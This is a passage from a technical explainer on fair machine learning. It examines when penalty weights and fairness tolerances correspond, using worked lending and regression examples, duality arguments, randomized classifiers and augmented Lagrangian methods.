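The other distance that Generali Lince and colleagues study is total variation. It is the smallest share of pairs with unequal predictions across all ways of pairing the people in A with the people in B. The size of the difference within a pair doesn't matter, so moving two predictions closer together doesn't reduce the total variation distance unless they become equal.

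Equalizing a pair with predictions $h_1$ and $h_2$ adds $k(h_1-h_2)^2$ to the squared error and reduces the penalty by $\lambda$. If the added error is at most $\lambda$, both people get the average of $h_1$ and $h_2$, weighted by group size. Otherwise both keep their original predictions. Solving the problem also involves choosing the pairs, which need not match people by rank.

An example with four people shows the contrast. Group A has predictions of 0.20 and 0.90, and group B has predictions of 0.10 and 0.50. Pairing by rank is best for both penalties here.

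| | Lower pair: A, B | Higher pair: A, B | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Squared Wasserstein, weight 0.75 | 0.1625, 0.1375 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.0625 |
| Total variation, weight 0.01 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Total variation, weight 0.05 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 |

Equalizing the lower pair increases the loss by 0.0025, and equalizing the higher pair increases it by 0.04. At any weight between those two numbers, half the pairs stay unequal, so the implied tolerance on total variation is 0.5. The tolerance drops to zero when the weight reaches 0.04. A small change in the weight can therefore have no effect, or it can change the predictions for everyone in the most unequal pairs.

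Generali Lince and colleagues connect the two penalties with positions in moral philosophy. They call the Wasserstein penalty egalitarian, since everyone moves a little toward the compromise, and the total variation penalty sufficientarian, since it secures equality for as many people as is feasible. The second label seems generous, because sufficientarians care that everyone has enough, and this penalty leaves the widest differences unchanged.

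### What happens in experiments

Generali Lince and colleagues illustrated the contrast on 5,000 simulated cases for which they knew the best predictor exactly. The Wasserstein penalty moved all the predictions smoothly toward the center, while the total variation penalty produced a cluster of identical predictions in the middle and left the extreme predictions unchanged. To compare the penalties fairly, they searched numerically for weights that left the same share of the base unfairness, such as 80% or 20%. They had to search because a formula for each pair of people does not give the total unfairness, which also depends on how the predictions are distributed.

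They then tested their method, FAUST, on three real datasets, without giving the model group membership at decision time. They predicted law students' first-year grades, violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, and the ages of people in census records. The sensitive attribute was race for the first two and gender for the third. FRAPPÉ, an existing method, uses gradient descent to train a small neural network that corrects a model's predictions, with a penalty on a different distance between distributions. The table gives the results at the strictest setting, as multiples of the values for the model with no fairness term.

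| Data | Squared error, FAUST | Wasserstein unfairness, FAUST | Squared error, FRAPPÉ | Wasserstein unfairness, FRAPPÉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.52 | 0.68 |
| Communities | 1.90 | 0.09 | 2.37 | 0.35 |
| Census | 1.06 | 0.07 | 1.06 | 0.10 |

In theory, the unfairness goes to zero as the weight grows, whichever of these distances the penalty uses. FAUST came fairly close to zero on all three datasets. It could hardly reach zero itself, because even a perfectly fair predictor shows some difference between groups in a finite sample. On the law school data, FRAPPÉ removed a third of the unfairness, and its error rose by half. As its weight increased, the error kept growing but the unfairness stopped falling, which Generali Lince and colleagues attribute to unstable optimization.

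Parity also raised the error by anywhere from 5% on the law school data to 90% on the communities data. A version of FAUST that did use group membership raised the error on the communities data by 64%. If the parabola held there, halving every difference would have raised the error by only about 16%.

Generali Lince and colleagues also found that models trained with the Wasserstein penalty had better trade-offs than models trained with the total variation penalty, even when they measured unfairness by total variation. By Everett's theorem, no model can beat an exact minimizer on the measure in its own penalty, so the explanation must lie in how FAUST computes the solution from data. FAUST estimates the best predictor from a sample and then fits a further model to extend the solution to new people. This further model may well smooth over the abrupt jumps that the total variation solution requires.

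### Loan decisions

The models so far predict numbers, but Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out the corresponding result for decisions to accept or reject. In their model, a bank sets a cutoff score for each group to maximize its expected profit minus a weight times a function of the difference between the groups' acceptance rates.

For any symmetric convex penalty function that is zero only at zero, the solution provably moves from the unconstrained policy to the policy with equal acceptance rates as the weight grows, and the acceptance rate of the group with the lower rate never falls. If the function is the absolute value, a finite weight is enough for full equality, as with the linear penalty above.

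The absolute-value penalty works like a subsidy of $\lambda/p_B$ for each loan to the group with the lower acceptance rate and a tax of $\lambda/p_A$ on each loan to the other group, where $p_B$ and $p_A$ are the two groups' shares of applicants. As long as the acceptance rates differ, the bank lends to anyone whose loan is profitable after the subsidy or tax.

How much the gap shrinks therefore depends on how many applicants are close to the cutoff. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the expected profit per loan is spread evenly from −\$400 to \$600 in group A and from −\$600 to \$400 in group B. Without a penalty, the bank accepts 60% of A and 40% of B. A weight of \$25 acts as a \$50 tax on each loan to A and a \$50 subsidy on each loan to B. The rates become 55% and 45%, and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Now suppose the profits are half as large, from −\$200 to \$300 in A and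 from −\$300 to \$200 in B. The base gap is still 0.20, but twice as many applicants lie within \$50 of the cutoff, so the same weight moves both rates to 50% and the gap to zero. Finding the implied tolerance therefore requires knowing how steeply the bank's profit falls as the gap shrinks, as well as the weight and the base gap.

The choice of weight can also affect whether borrowers benefit. Liu and colleagues simulated lending with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, assuming that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points and a repaid loan raises it by 75. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, the most profitable policy did not lower the average score of black borrowers, but equal acceptance rates did, because more of the additional borrowers defaulted. As the weight grows, the acceptance rate for black applicants rises steadily from its level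 under the first policy to its level under the second, so at some weight in between, the average change in their scores turns from a gain into a loss.

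## When does every tolerance have a matching weight?

Everett's theorem gives a tolerance for each weight, but a bank whose regulator has already set a tolerance needs to find a weight whose penalized solution has that gap. In the list of four models, no such weight existed for a tolerance of 0.10. If the loss and the gap are both convex functions of the parameters, and at least one model has a gap strictly below the tolerance (Slater's condition), the constrained solution always minimizes the penalized objective at some finite weight.

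### Why the weight exists

Let $T(\varepsilon)$ be the height of the trade-off curve at tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $w^*$ be the constrained solution at that tolerance. The argument has three steps.

1. The curve is convex. Take the best models at two tolerances and average their parameters. Because $L$ and $C$ are convex, the blended model has at most the average of the two losses and at most the average of the two gaps. So the curve at the midpoint is no higher than the straight line between the two points.
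2. A convex curve has a supporting line at $\varepsilon$, which is a straight line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. Call its slope $-\lambda$. The curve never rises as the tolerance grows, so $\lambda \ge 0$, and for every tolerance $e$,
$$T(e) \ge T(\varepsilon) - \lambda\,(e - \varepsilon).$$
3. Any model $w$ has a loss of at least $T(C(w))$. Setting $e = C(w)$ gives
$$L(w) + \lambda C(w) \;\ge\; T(\varepsilon) + \lambda\varepsilon \;\ge\; L(w^*) + \lambda C(w^*).$$
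The last inequality holds because $w^*$ has loss $T(\varepsilon)$ and a gap of at most $\varepsilon$.

So $w^*$ minimizes the penalized objective at weight $\lambda$. Setting $w = w^*$ turns both inequalities in step 3 into equalities, so if $\lambda$ is positive, $w^*$ has a gap of exactly $\varepsilon$.

Step 2 uses Slater's condition, which requires a model with a gap strictly below $\varepsilon$. Such a model guarantees that the curve continues to the left of $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is needed because a convex curve can become vertical at its left end, and then no line with a finite slope supports it there. The condition is usually easy to satisfy for fairness gaps, since a model that gives everyone the same prediction has a gap of zero, which is below every positive tolerance.

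The same line limits how large the weight can be. If a model $w_0$ has a gap below $\varepsilon$, then

$$\lambda \;\le\; \frac{L(w_0) - T(\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon - C(w_0)}.$$

The bank doesn't know $T(\varepsilon)$ in advance, but it can substitute the loss of its model with no fairness term, which is no higher than $T(\varepsilon)$. In the earlier example with two equal groups and a base gap of 0.20, closing the gap completely added 0.01 to the squared error. For a tolerance of 0.05, the weight on the gap is therefore at most $0.01/0.05 = 0.20$. The correct weight was 0.075, so the bound is loose, but the bank can use it as the upper limit of its search.

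Convexity is the harder condition to meet. The difference between two groups' average predictions is convex if the predictions are linear in the parameters, as in linear regression. The difference between acceptance rates at a fixed cutoff is not convex, and the difference between the average probabilities that a logistic regression predicts is generally not convex either. This is one reason Zafar and colleagues bounded a covariance instead.

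Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result more briefly. They assume that the functions are differentiable, the constrained solution lies in the interior of the parameter space, and a multiplier exists. The gradient of $L + \lambda C$ is then zero at the constrained solution, and a convex function has its global minimum wherever its gradient is zero. They accept that fixed penalties are justified in this setting if the correct coefficients are known, which they say is rare.

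### Kinks and straight stretches

Where the trade-off curve is smooth, the only supporting line is the tangent, so the multiplier is the negative of the curve's slope. At a kink, many lines support the curve, so many weights lead to the same tolerance. Along a straight stretch, the same line supports the curve at every point, so one weight leads to many tolerances.

Both cases occur in a small lending example. Suppose the bank can accept each applicant with any probability from 0 to 1, and the loss is the error rate. The two groups are the same size. With no fairness term, the bank accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which is 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Two sets of applicants are close to the cutoff:

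- A tenth of group A has a 55% chance of repaying. Rejecting them raises the error rate by 0.005 and lowers the gap by 0.10.
- A tenth of group B has a 35% chance of repaying. Accepting them raises the error rate by 0.015 and lowers the gap by 0.10.

Switching anyone else adds more to the loss. Shrinking the gap therefore adds at least 0.05 to the loss per unit of reduction until the gap falls to 0.10, and at least 0.15 per unit after that.

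| Weight | Gap of the penalized solution | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| exactly 0.05 | anything from 0.10 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.005 |
| between 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| exactly 0.15 | anything from 0 to 0.10 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| above 0.15 | 0 | 0.020 |

A tolerance of 0.10 is at a kink and is easy to reach, because any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 gives that gap. A tolerance of 0.15 is on a straight stretch. The constrained solution accepts the borderline applicants in A with a probability of one half, which adds 0.0025 to the error rate. The theorem guarantees a matching weight, which here is 0.05. But at that weight, the solutions with gaps of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 all have the same added error plus penalty, 0.010. A solver could therefore return a model that breaks the regulator's limit, or one that is stricter than necessary. Changing the weight slightly doesn't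 help, because the gap becomes 0.20 if the weight is lower and 0.10 if it is higher.

So a matching weight guarantees that the constrained solution is among the minimizers of the penalized objective. If there are other minimizers, the bank still has to pick one that solves the constrained problem. Any minimizer with a gap of exactly $\varepsilon$ solves it, by Everett's theorem.

If the loss is strictly convex, each weight has one solution and one implied tolerance. Two different models cannot tie for the minimum, because their average would have a lower total than either. The trade-off curve therefore has no straight stretches except the flat part beyond the base gap.

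### A formula for the weight in fair regression

*FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) covers a case of this kind. The loss is the squared error, and the predictor is a linear combination $f = b^\top\beta$ of basis functions $b = (b_1, \dots, b_k)$. The basis functions can be existing trained models, new models, or mathematical functions such as polynomials. Only the coefficients $\beta$ are left to choose. The loss is strictly convex in $\beta$ as long as no basis function is a linear combination of the others.

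They write the fairness gap as $|\mathbb E[g f]|$, where the function $g$ turns the average into a difference between groups. For the gap in average predictions, $g$ is $1/p$ for people in A and $-1/q$ for people in B, where $p$ and $q$ are the groups' shares. Other choices of $g$ compare only people with a given outcome, such as those who would repay.

The constrained problem minimizes the squared error subject to $(\mathbb E[g_j f])^2 \le \varepsilon_j^2$ for each of several gaps. The penalized problem adds $\lambda_j(\mathbb E[g_j f])^2$ for each gap instead, so the weights multiply squared gaps here. With $a_j = \mathbb E[g_j b]$, its solution is

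$$\beta_\lambda = \Bigl(\mathbb E[bb^\top] + \sum_j \lambda_j\, a_j a_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\mathbb E[Yb].$$

Two propositions connect the penalized and constrained problems. Proposition 3, which is Everett's theorem for this setting, translates weights into tolerances. Mishler and Kennedy value this because they find tolerances "arguably easier to reason about". Proposition 2 is the converse. For every constrained solution, there are nonnegative weights that give the same penalized solution.

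The weights are unique if the constraints that hold with equality have linearly independent gradients. If the bank enters the same gap twice by mistake, the vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ are identical, and only the sum of the weights affects the solution. Weights of 0.75 and 0 therefore give the same model as weights of 0.25 and 0.50.

With a single gap, the closed form also yields the implied tolerance. Write $M = \mathbb E[bb^\top]$ and drop the subscript on $a$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after adding a term of the form $\lambda aa^\top$, gives

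$$(M + \lambda aa^\top)^{-1} = M^{-1} - \frac{\lambda\, M^{-1}aa^\top M^{-1}}{1 + \lambda s}, \qquad s = a^\top M^{-1} a.$$

Multiplying by $a^\top$ on the left and $\mathbb E[Yb]$ on the right turns the first term into $a^\top\beta_0$, the signed gap of the model with no penalty, and the second into $\lambda s/(1+\lambda s)$ times the same number. If $g_0$ is the base gap, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{g_0}{1 + \lambda s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{g_0}{\varepsilon} - 1\right).$$

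The number $s$ measures how well the basis functions can distinguish the groups. For the gap in average predictions, $s = R^2/(pq)$ if the basis functions include a constant, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that a linear regression on the basis functions explains. If group membership is one of the basis functions, $R^2$ is 1, and for two equal groups $s$ is 4. A weight of 0.75 then leaves a quarter of the gap, as in the example with two groups. If the only information is a feature that correctly indicates the group with a probability of 75%, $R^2$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 1. A weight of 0.75 then leaves 57% of the gap, and reducing a base gap of 0.20 to 0.05 requires a weight of 3 instead of 0.75.

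The bank can compute both $g_0$ and $s$ from the data before it solves any penalized problem. In this setting it can choose a positive tolerance, calculate the weight and get exactly that gap on the training data. With several gaps it would have to solve for the weights jointly, because each penalty also changes the other gaps.

The closed form also makes it fast to try many weights. In an experiment on predicting high incomes from US census data, Mishler and Kennedy trained five ordinary models, then computed and evaluated 1,331 combinations of them in 25 seconds, each with different penalty weights on three gaps. One run of adversarial debiasing took about a minute. The combination with no penalty had a squared error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.19 between the average predictions for men and women. Among the penalized combinations, the one with the best balance of squared error and this gap had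 an error of 0.16 and a gap of 0.04.

When they added three models from existing fairness methods to the basis, the corresponding figures were 0.15 and 0.01. A plausible reason is that reducing the gap from $g_0$ to $\varepsilon$ adds $(g_0 - \varepsilon)^2/s$ to the squared error, and adding basis functions can raise $s$ but never lower it.

### A tolerance of zero

Mishler and Kennedy allow tolerances of zero, but Proposition 2 fails at zero. As in the two-group example, no finite weight on a squared gap can reduce the gap to zero, because $g_0/(1 + \lambda s)$ stays positive unless the base gap $g_0$ is zero. For the bank with $s = 4$ and a base gap of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.01 requires a weight of 4.75, and a tolerance of 0.001 requires 49.75.

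Mishler and Kennedy's proof has an error in the step where they conclude that multipliers exist because the constrained problem is convex and feasible. Feasibility is enough when the constraints are linear, but theirs bound squares, so the proof also needs a condition such as Slater's, which requires a model that satisfies every constraint strictly. No model does when $\varepsilon = 0$, because a square can't be less than zero.

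The trade-off curve plotted against the squared tolerance steepens as the tolerance approaches zero and is vertical at zero, so no line with a finite slope supports it there. If the curve is plotted against the tolerance itself, its slope at zero is finite, which is why the linear penalty could close the gap completely.

The proposition can fail only when a tolerance is zero. If all the tolerances are positive, the model with $\beta = 0$ satisfies Slater's condition because it has no gaps. Even with a tolerance of zero, the penalized solutions converge to the constrained solution as the weight grows. But a bank that has to guarantee exact parity can't do so with a squared penalty, and should solve the constrained problem or penalize the absolute gap.

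### Randomized classifiers

If the bank chooses each applicant's probability of acceptance directly, acceptance rates are linear in those probabilities, whereas acceptance rates at a fixed cutoff are not convex in a model's parameters. Menon and Williamson use this linearity to prove that the penalty and constraint problems are equivalent for randomized classifiers when there are finitely many kinds of applicants.

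A classifier is then a list $f$ of probabilities, one for each kind. Apart from a constant, the error rate is a weighted sum $\ell^\top f$, and the signed difference between the acceptance rates is another, $d^\top f$. Minimizing the first while keeping the second between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Such problems have strong duality, which means that the constrained minimum equals the best lower bound from penalized problems:

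$$\min_{\substack{0 \le f \le 1\\ |d^\top f| \le \varepsilon}} \ell^\top f \;=\; \max_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0}\;\Bigl[\min_{0 \le f \le 1}\bigl(\ell + (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,d\bigr)^\top f \;-\; (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)\,\varepsilon\Bigr].$$

The inner minimization on the right is a penalized problem with weight $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$. So for every tolerance that some classifier meets, there is a weight at which the two sides are equal. Because the constraints are linear, the proof doesn't need a strictly feasible classifier, and it covers a tolerance of zero. Menon and Williamson restrict the proof to finitely many kinds of applicants because duality is subtler for infinite linear programs.

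The penalized problem is also easy to solve, because the bank can consider each applicant separately. When the loss is the error rate, the bank accepts an applicant whose chance of repaying is above a threshold and rejects one whose chance is below it. The threshold is one half, adjusted up or down by an amount that depends on the weight and on how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. Finding the matching weight therefore requires only two estimates for each person, the probability of repaying and the probability of belonging to a group. The bank can try different weights without retraining the models that produce these estimates.

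If the result is exactly zero, either decision is optimal for the penalized problem, which causes the same difficulty as the borderline applicants in the lending example. Menon and Williamson warn that strong duality guarantees that the optimal values agree, but not that every minimizer of the penalized problem solves the constrained one.

In their extreme case, each person's probability of a good outcome equals their probability of belonging to the favored group, and both kinds of mistake cost the same in the two predictions. Then any gain in accuracy is an equal loss in fairness. Suppose, for example, that everyone in A repays, everyone in B defaults, and the groups are the same size. If the bank accepts A at least as often as B, its error rate is $(1 - C)/2$, where $C$ is the gap. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalized total is

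$$\frac{1 - C}{2} + \frac{C}{2} = \frac12$$

for all such classifiers. The perfectly accurate one, with a gap of 1, ties with one that accepts everybody. The weight of 0.5 matches every tolerance between 0 and 1, and for that reason it doesn't help the bank to meet any of them.

Exact ties on this scale are unlikely in real data, where applicants differ in many ways and few have a score of exactly zero. They are more likely when a model uses only a few categories, because each category then contains many applicants with the same score. When ties occur, the bank can first find the matching weight, then set the acceptance probability of the tied applicants so that the gap equals the tolerance.

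### Several sensitive attributes

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends this result from two groups to many. It combines attributes such as race and gender into one attribute with a value for each combination, so two binary attributes make four groups. The constraint requires each group's acceptance rate, or another rate such as its error rate, to be within $\delta$ of the rate for the whole population.

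Each group then has an upper and a lower limit, and its weight is again the difference between the two multipliers. Yang and colleagues use the same duality argument to show that every tolerance has a matching vector of weights. The constrained and penalized minimum values differ by a constant, the tolerance times the sum of the multipliers. Yang and colleagues drop this constant in their proof and state that the two values are equal. The omission doesn't affect which classifiers are optimal.

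A more serious objection is that they apply the duality of linear programs to applicants with continuous features, the infinite case that Menon and Williamson had set aside. Duality still holds for any positive tolerance because the problem satisfies Slater's condition. A classifier that accepts each applicant with probability one half has the same acceptance rate and the same error rate in every group, so it is strictly within all the limits. Since the problem is also convex and has finitely many constraints, the supporting-line argument works with a plane in place of the line.

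The resulting rule again compares each applicant's chance of repaying with a personal threshold. Under demographic parity, when the loss is the error rate, the threshold is

$$\frac12 + \sum_m \lambda_m\,\frac{P(m \mid x)}{P(m)} - \sum_m \lambda_m,$$

where $P(m)$ is group $m$'s share of the population and $P(m \mid x)$ is the probability that an applicant with features $x$ belongs to it. If the classifier can use group membership, this is simply one constant threshold for each group.

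The weights are not unique here. Adding the same multiple of $P(m)$ to every $\lambda_m$ leaves the thresholds unchanged, because the groups' deviations from the overall rate always average to zero and the constraints are therefore not independent. With four equal groups, for example, the weights 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02 give the same classifier as 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01. An auditor therefore can't tell how a group is treated from its weight alone.

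The weights can also be hard to find even when they are known to exist. Yang and colleagues chose theirs by grid search between −1 and 1. With 21 values for each weight, a full grid for four groups has 194,481 points. Fixing one weight at zero, which the redundancy permits if the range for the others is wide enough, cuts this to 9,261. That is manageable for the version of their method that only adjusts thresholds, but much less so for the version that trains a new classifier at each setting. However, the version that retrains often had the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the COMPAS data, which concern whether defendants reoffend.

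## Why can some tolerances be reached by no weight?

For convex problems, a matching weight exists because the trade-off curve has a supporting line at the chosen tolerance. If the curve isn't convex, there may be no such line. In that case, the constrained problem still has a solution, but that solution doesn't minimize the penalized objective at any weight.

### The lower convex hull

Each available model can be plotted as a point, with its gap on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical axis. At weight $\lambda$, models with the same penalized total lie on a line of slope $-\lambda$, and lower lines have lower totals. Minimizing the total therefore means sliding such a line up from below until it first touches a point. That point must be on the lower convex hull, which is the underside of the smallest convex region containing all the points. Where the trade-off curve lies above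 the hull, a line of any slope touches another point first, so no weight selects the models there.

Suppose the bank has four classifiers, all of which favor the same group. (The letters A to D stand for classifiers in this section, not groups.)

| Classifier | Error | Gap | Total at $\lambda = 0.2$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Total at $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.140** | 0.200 | 0.400 |
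| B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.146 | **0.170** | 0.250 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | **0.200** |
| D | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.245 |

A tolerance of 0.06 permits only C and D, and D has the lower error. But D has a lower total than B only if the weight is above 1.33, and a lower total than C only if the weight is below 0.6. No weight meets both conditions. The penalized solution is A for weights below 0.25, B for weights between 0.25 and 0.875, and C for larger weights. A bank that uses a penalty and has to meet the tolerance will therefore get C, which makes 300 more errors than D per 10,000 applicants.

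The lower bounds from penalized problems are also all below the lowest permitted error here. The highest bound is $0.20 - 0.875 \times 0.06 = 0.1475$, from $\lambda = 0.875$, where B and C tie with a total of 0.20. The best permitted classifier has an error of 0.17. The difference of 0.0225 is the duality gap, which was zero in the convex case.

### A test for a matching weight

Lombardi and colleagues state the general form of this test as their Theorem 2. With a single gap, a constrained solution $w^*$ minimizes the penalized objective at weight $\lambda \ge 0$ if and only if

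$$\max_{C(w) > C(w^*)} \frac{L(w^*) - L(w)}{C(w) - C(w^*)} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \min_{C(w) < C(w^*)} \frac{L(w) - L(w^*)}{C(w^*) - C(w)}.$$

The left side is the most loss the bank could save per unit of extra gap by switching to another model. The right side is the least loss it would have to add per unit of gap removed. For classifier B the limits are 0.25 and 0.875, so any weight between them works. For D the lower limit is 1.33 and the upper limit is 0.6, so no weight works. With several constraints, the limits on each weight depend on the other weights, so a matching vector of weights has to satisfy all the limits together.

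Lombardi and colleagues illustrate an unattainable solution with a case in which the penalized objective has no lower limit at any weight. That can't happen with the error rate, the squared error or the logistic loss, because they are never negative. Dents are the more relevant obstacle for fairness problems.

The test compares $w^*$ with every other model, so a bank can run it on a list of classifiers but not on a neural network. Ramirez and colleagues add that checking for a dent at a given tolerance requires the trade-off curve near that tolerance, which means solving the constrained problem first. In a sweep over weights, the gap jumps from 0.08 to 0 at a weight of 0.875. Such a jump may indicate a dent, but a straight stretch of the curve also produces one.

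### A smooth example

The trade-off curve can have dents even when the choice isn't limited to a short list of models. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with one parameter $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, where the loss is $\cos x$ and the constraint is $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. The loss falls as $x$ grows, so the solution is the largest permitted value, $x^* = \arcsin \varepsilon$. The trade-off curve is therefore $\sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}$, a quarter circle that bulges upward between its endpoints.

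The penalized objective is $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$. Its second derivative is negative inside the interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. The objective equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. Every weight below 1 therefore gives $x = \pi/2$, the solution without the constraint, and every weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which has the highest possible loss. At a weight of 1, both ends are minimizers.

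A Lagrange multiplier exists here, but using it as the penalty weight doesn't recover the constrained solution. For a tolerance of 0.6, the solution has a loss of 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.75. At that weight, the penalized objective has its maximum, 1.25, at the constrained solution, compared with 1 at $x = 0$ and 0.75 at $x = \pi/2$.

Ramirez and colleagues then let the weight adapt during training, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it while the constraint is satisfied with slack. The plain version of this method also failed, either circling the solution or getting stuck at an endpoint, depending on the tolerance. It worked once they damped it with a PI controller, which adds a term proportional to the current violation to the accumulated weight. After 1,000 steps, the damped version had found $\arcsin \varepsilon$ at every tolerance they tested, and the weight had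 settled at the Lagrange multiplier. Training with the weight fixed at that value from the start fails. The damped method succeeds because it adjusts the weight as soon as $x$ drifts away from the solution.

### Where dents come from

Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, prove a result that helps explain when dents arise. Suppose a score correctly ranks the members of each group by their chance of repaying. As the bank accepts more of a group, each new applicant is less likely to repay than the one before, so the error falls more and more slowly and then rises faster and faster. The error is therefore a convex function of the group's acceptance rate, provided the bank can randomize at the cutoff to reach the rates in between. Adding the two groups' errors keeps the problem convex, so the trade-off curve has no dents.

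Without randomization, the dents should still be small if few applicants share a score. With 1,000 applicants in each group and no ties, cutoffs can set each group's acceptance rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Larger dents occur only if many people share a score, the choice of models is narrow, or the scores rank people wrongly.

Nachum and Jiang construct an example of wrong ranking with two groups of equal size. In group 1, the top quarter by score all have good outcomes, the next quarter all have bad ones, and each person in the bottom half has a 60% chance of a good one. In group 2, the middle half all have good outcomes and the top and bottom quarters all have bad ones. Scores are spread evenly, so a cutoff can produce any acceptance rate. The best cutoffs are as follows.

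| Tolerance | Accepted in group 1 | Accepted in group 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 75% | 0.350 |
| 0.50 or more | 25% | 75% | 0.275 |

At a tolerance of 0.25, the straight line between the first and last rows is at 0.325, below the actual error of 0.350. Weights below 0.2 give a gap of 0.50 and weights above 0.2 give exact parity, so no weight gives a gap in between. Nachum and Jiang use the example to make a different complaint, that people in group 1 first gain and then lose as the tolerance loosens from zero, although one would expect each person's prediction to move in only one direction.

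### Choosing a classifier by lot

The bank can fill a dent by drawing a classifier at random for each applicant. If it uses classifier B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, the gap is $0.75 \times 0.08 = 0.06$ and the expected error is $0.75 \times 0.13 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.1475$. This mixture meets the tolerance with an error 0.0225 lower than D's and closes the duality gap.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds a general method on this idea. The method assigns a probability to each classifier. Strong duality holds because the objective and constraints are linear in those probabilities, as in the linear program of Menon and Williamson. The method treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses classifiers and the other puts weight on violated constraints, and it returns a distribution over classifiers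 rather than a single classifier.

With one fairness constraint, a distribution over two classifiers is enough, as Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) note in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*. This is because any point on the lower hull of the plot of gaps and losses lies on a segment between two corners. For $m$ constraints, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) shows how to shrink the distribution to $m + 1$ models without making it worse.

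Mixtures can help even more when classifiers favor different groups, because their gaps then partly cancel. In Nachum and Jiang's example, the bank can use the cutoffs in the last row of the table for a third of applicants and those in the middle row for the other two thirds. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 75%, and the error is 0.325. The lowest error at parity with a single pair of cutoffs is 0.375.

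However, Nachum and Jiang call randomized decisions "capricious" if each person gets one draw and "exploitable" if people can try again. Someone whom C accepts and B rejects has a 25% chance of getting a loan on each application, and so a 76% chance of at least one acceptance in five tries. Repeated applications also change the groups' acceptance rates, so the bank's calculated 0.06 would no longer hold.

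A lottery can also hide unequal treatment by the classifiers it mixes. Bechavod and colleagues describe a lender with two classifiers, one that accepts all women and no men and one that does the reverse. Choosing between them with equal probability gives every applicant the same chance of acceptance and equalizes both kinds of error rate. But if the lender drew once a day instead of once per applicant, it would reject every applicant of one sex each day. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it drew between B and C once a year, it would exceed the regulator's tolerance in three years out of four on average.

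*FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) adapts the weights while training a single model, so it does not need to choose at random among several models. It reports good results in practice but acknowledges having no formal duality guarantee.

### Curved penalties

A penalty can be proportional to the square of the gap instead of the gap itself. Squaring makes the difference between gaps of 0.08 and 0.05 count more than the difference between gaps of 0.03 and 0. With this penalty, D has the lowest total of the four classifiers at any weight between about 10.3 and 12. At a weight of 11, for example, the totals are 0.540 for A, 0.2004 for B, 0.200 for C and 0.1975 for D.

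Squaring the gap does not fix the cosine example. The objective becomes $\cos x + \mu \sin^2 x$. Since $\sin^2 x = 1 - \cos^2 x$, this is a downward-opening parabola in $\cos x$ whenever $\mu$ is positive, so its minimum is still at an endpoint. Squaring changes the shape of the trade-off curve that the line has to touch, and the new curve may or may not be convex at the chosen tolerance.

The augmented Lagrangian is a more reliable repair because its curve is centered near the tolerance instead of at zero. Write $v = C(w) - \varepsilon$ for the amount by which a model exceeds the tolerance. With two coefficients, $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\alpha > 0$, the objective is

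$$L(w) + \lambda v + \alpha v^2 \quad \text{if } v \ge -\frac{\lambda}{2\alpha}, \qquad L(w) - \frac{\lambda^2}{4\alpha} \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

The second case keeps the penalty from counting against models that are well within the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.06, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 50$, the totals are 1.22 for A, 0.170 for B, 0.195 for C and 0.165 for D, so D has the lowest total. D is the best single classifier, but its error is higher than that of the lottery between B and C.

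The formula also works in the cosine example. At a tolerance of 0.6 and with $\lambda = 0.75$, the second derivative of the ordinary penalized objective is $-1.25$ at the constrained solution. The quadratic term adds $2\alpha \cos^2 x^* = 1.28\,\alpha$, so the solution becomes a local minimum when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.98. It becomes the global minimum when $\alpha$ exceeds 3.125. Ramirez and colleagues explain the success of their damped weights in the same way, since the PI updates are equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), on fine-tuning language models under constraints, also describes the quadratic term as a correction for curvature and reports that the augmented version outperformed the standard one.

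Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, prove that the augmented Lagrangian has no duality gap under four conditions, none of which is convexity:

- The loss is bounded below.
- The set of allowed parameters is closed.
- The model, the loss and the constraint functions are continuous.
- For some limits slightly looser than the problem's own, the parameters that meet them form a closed and bounded set.

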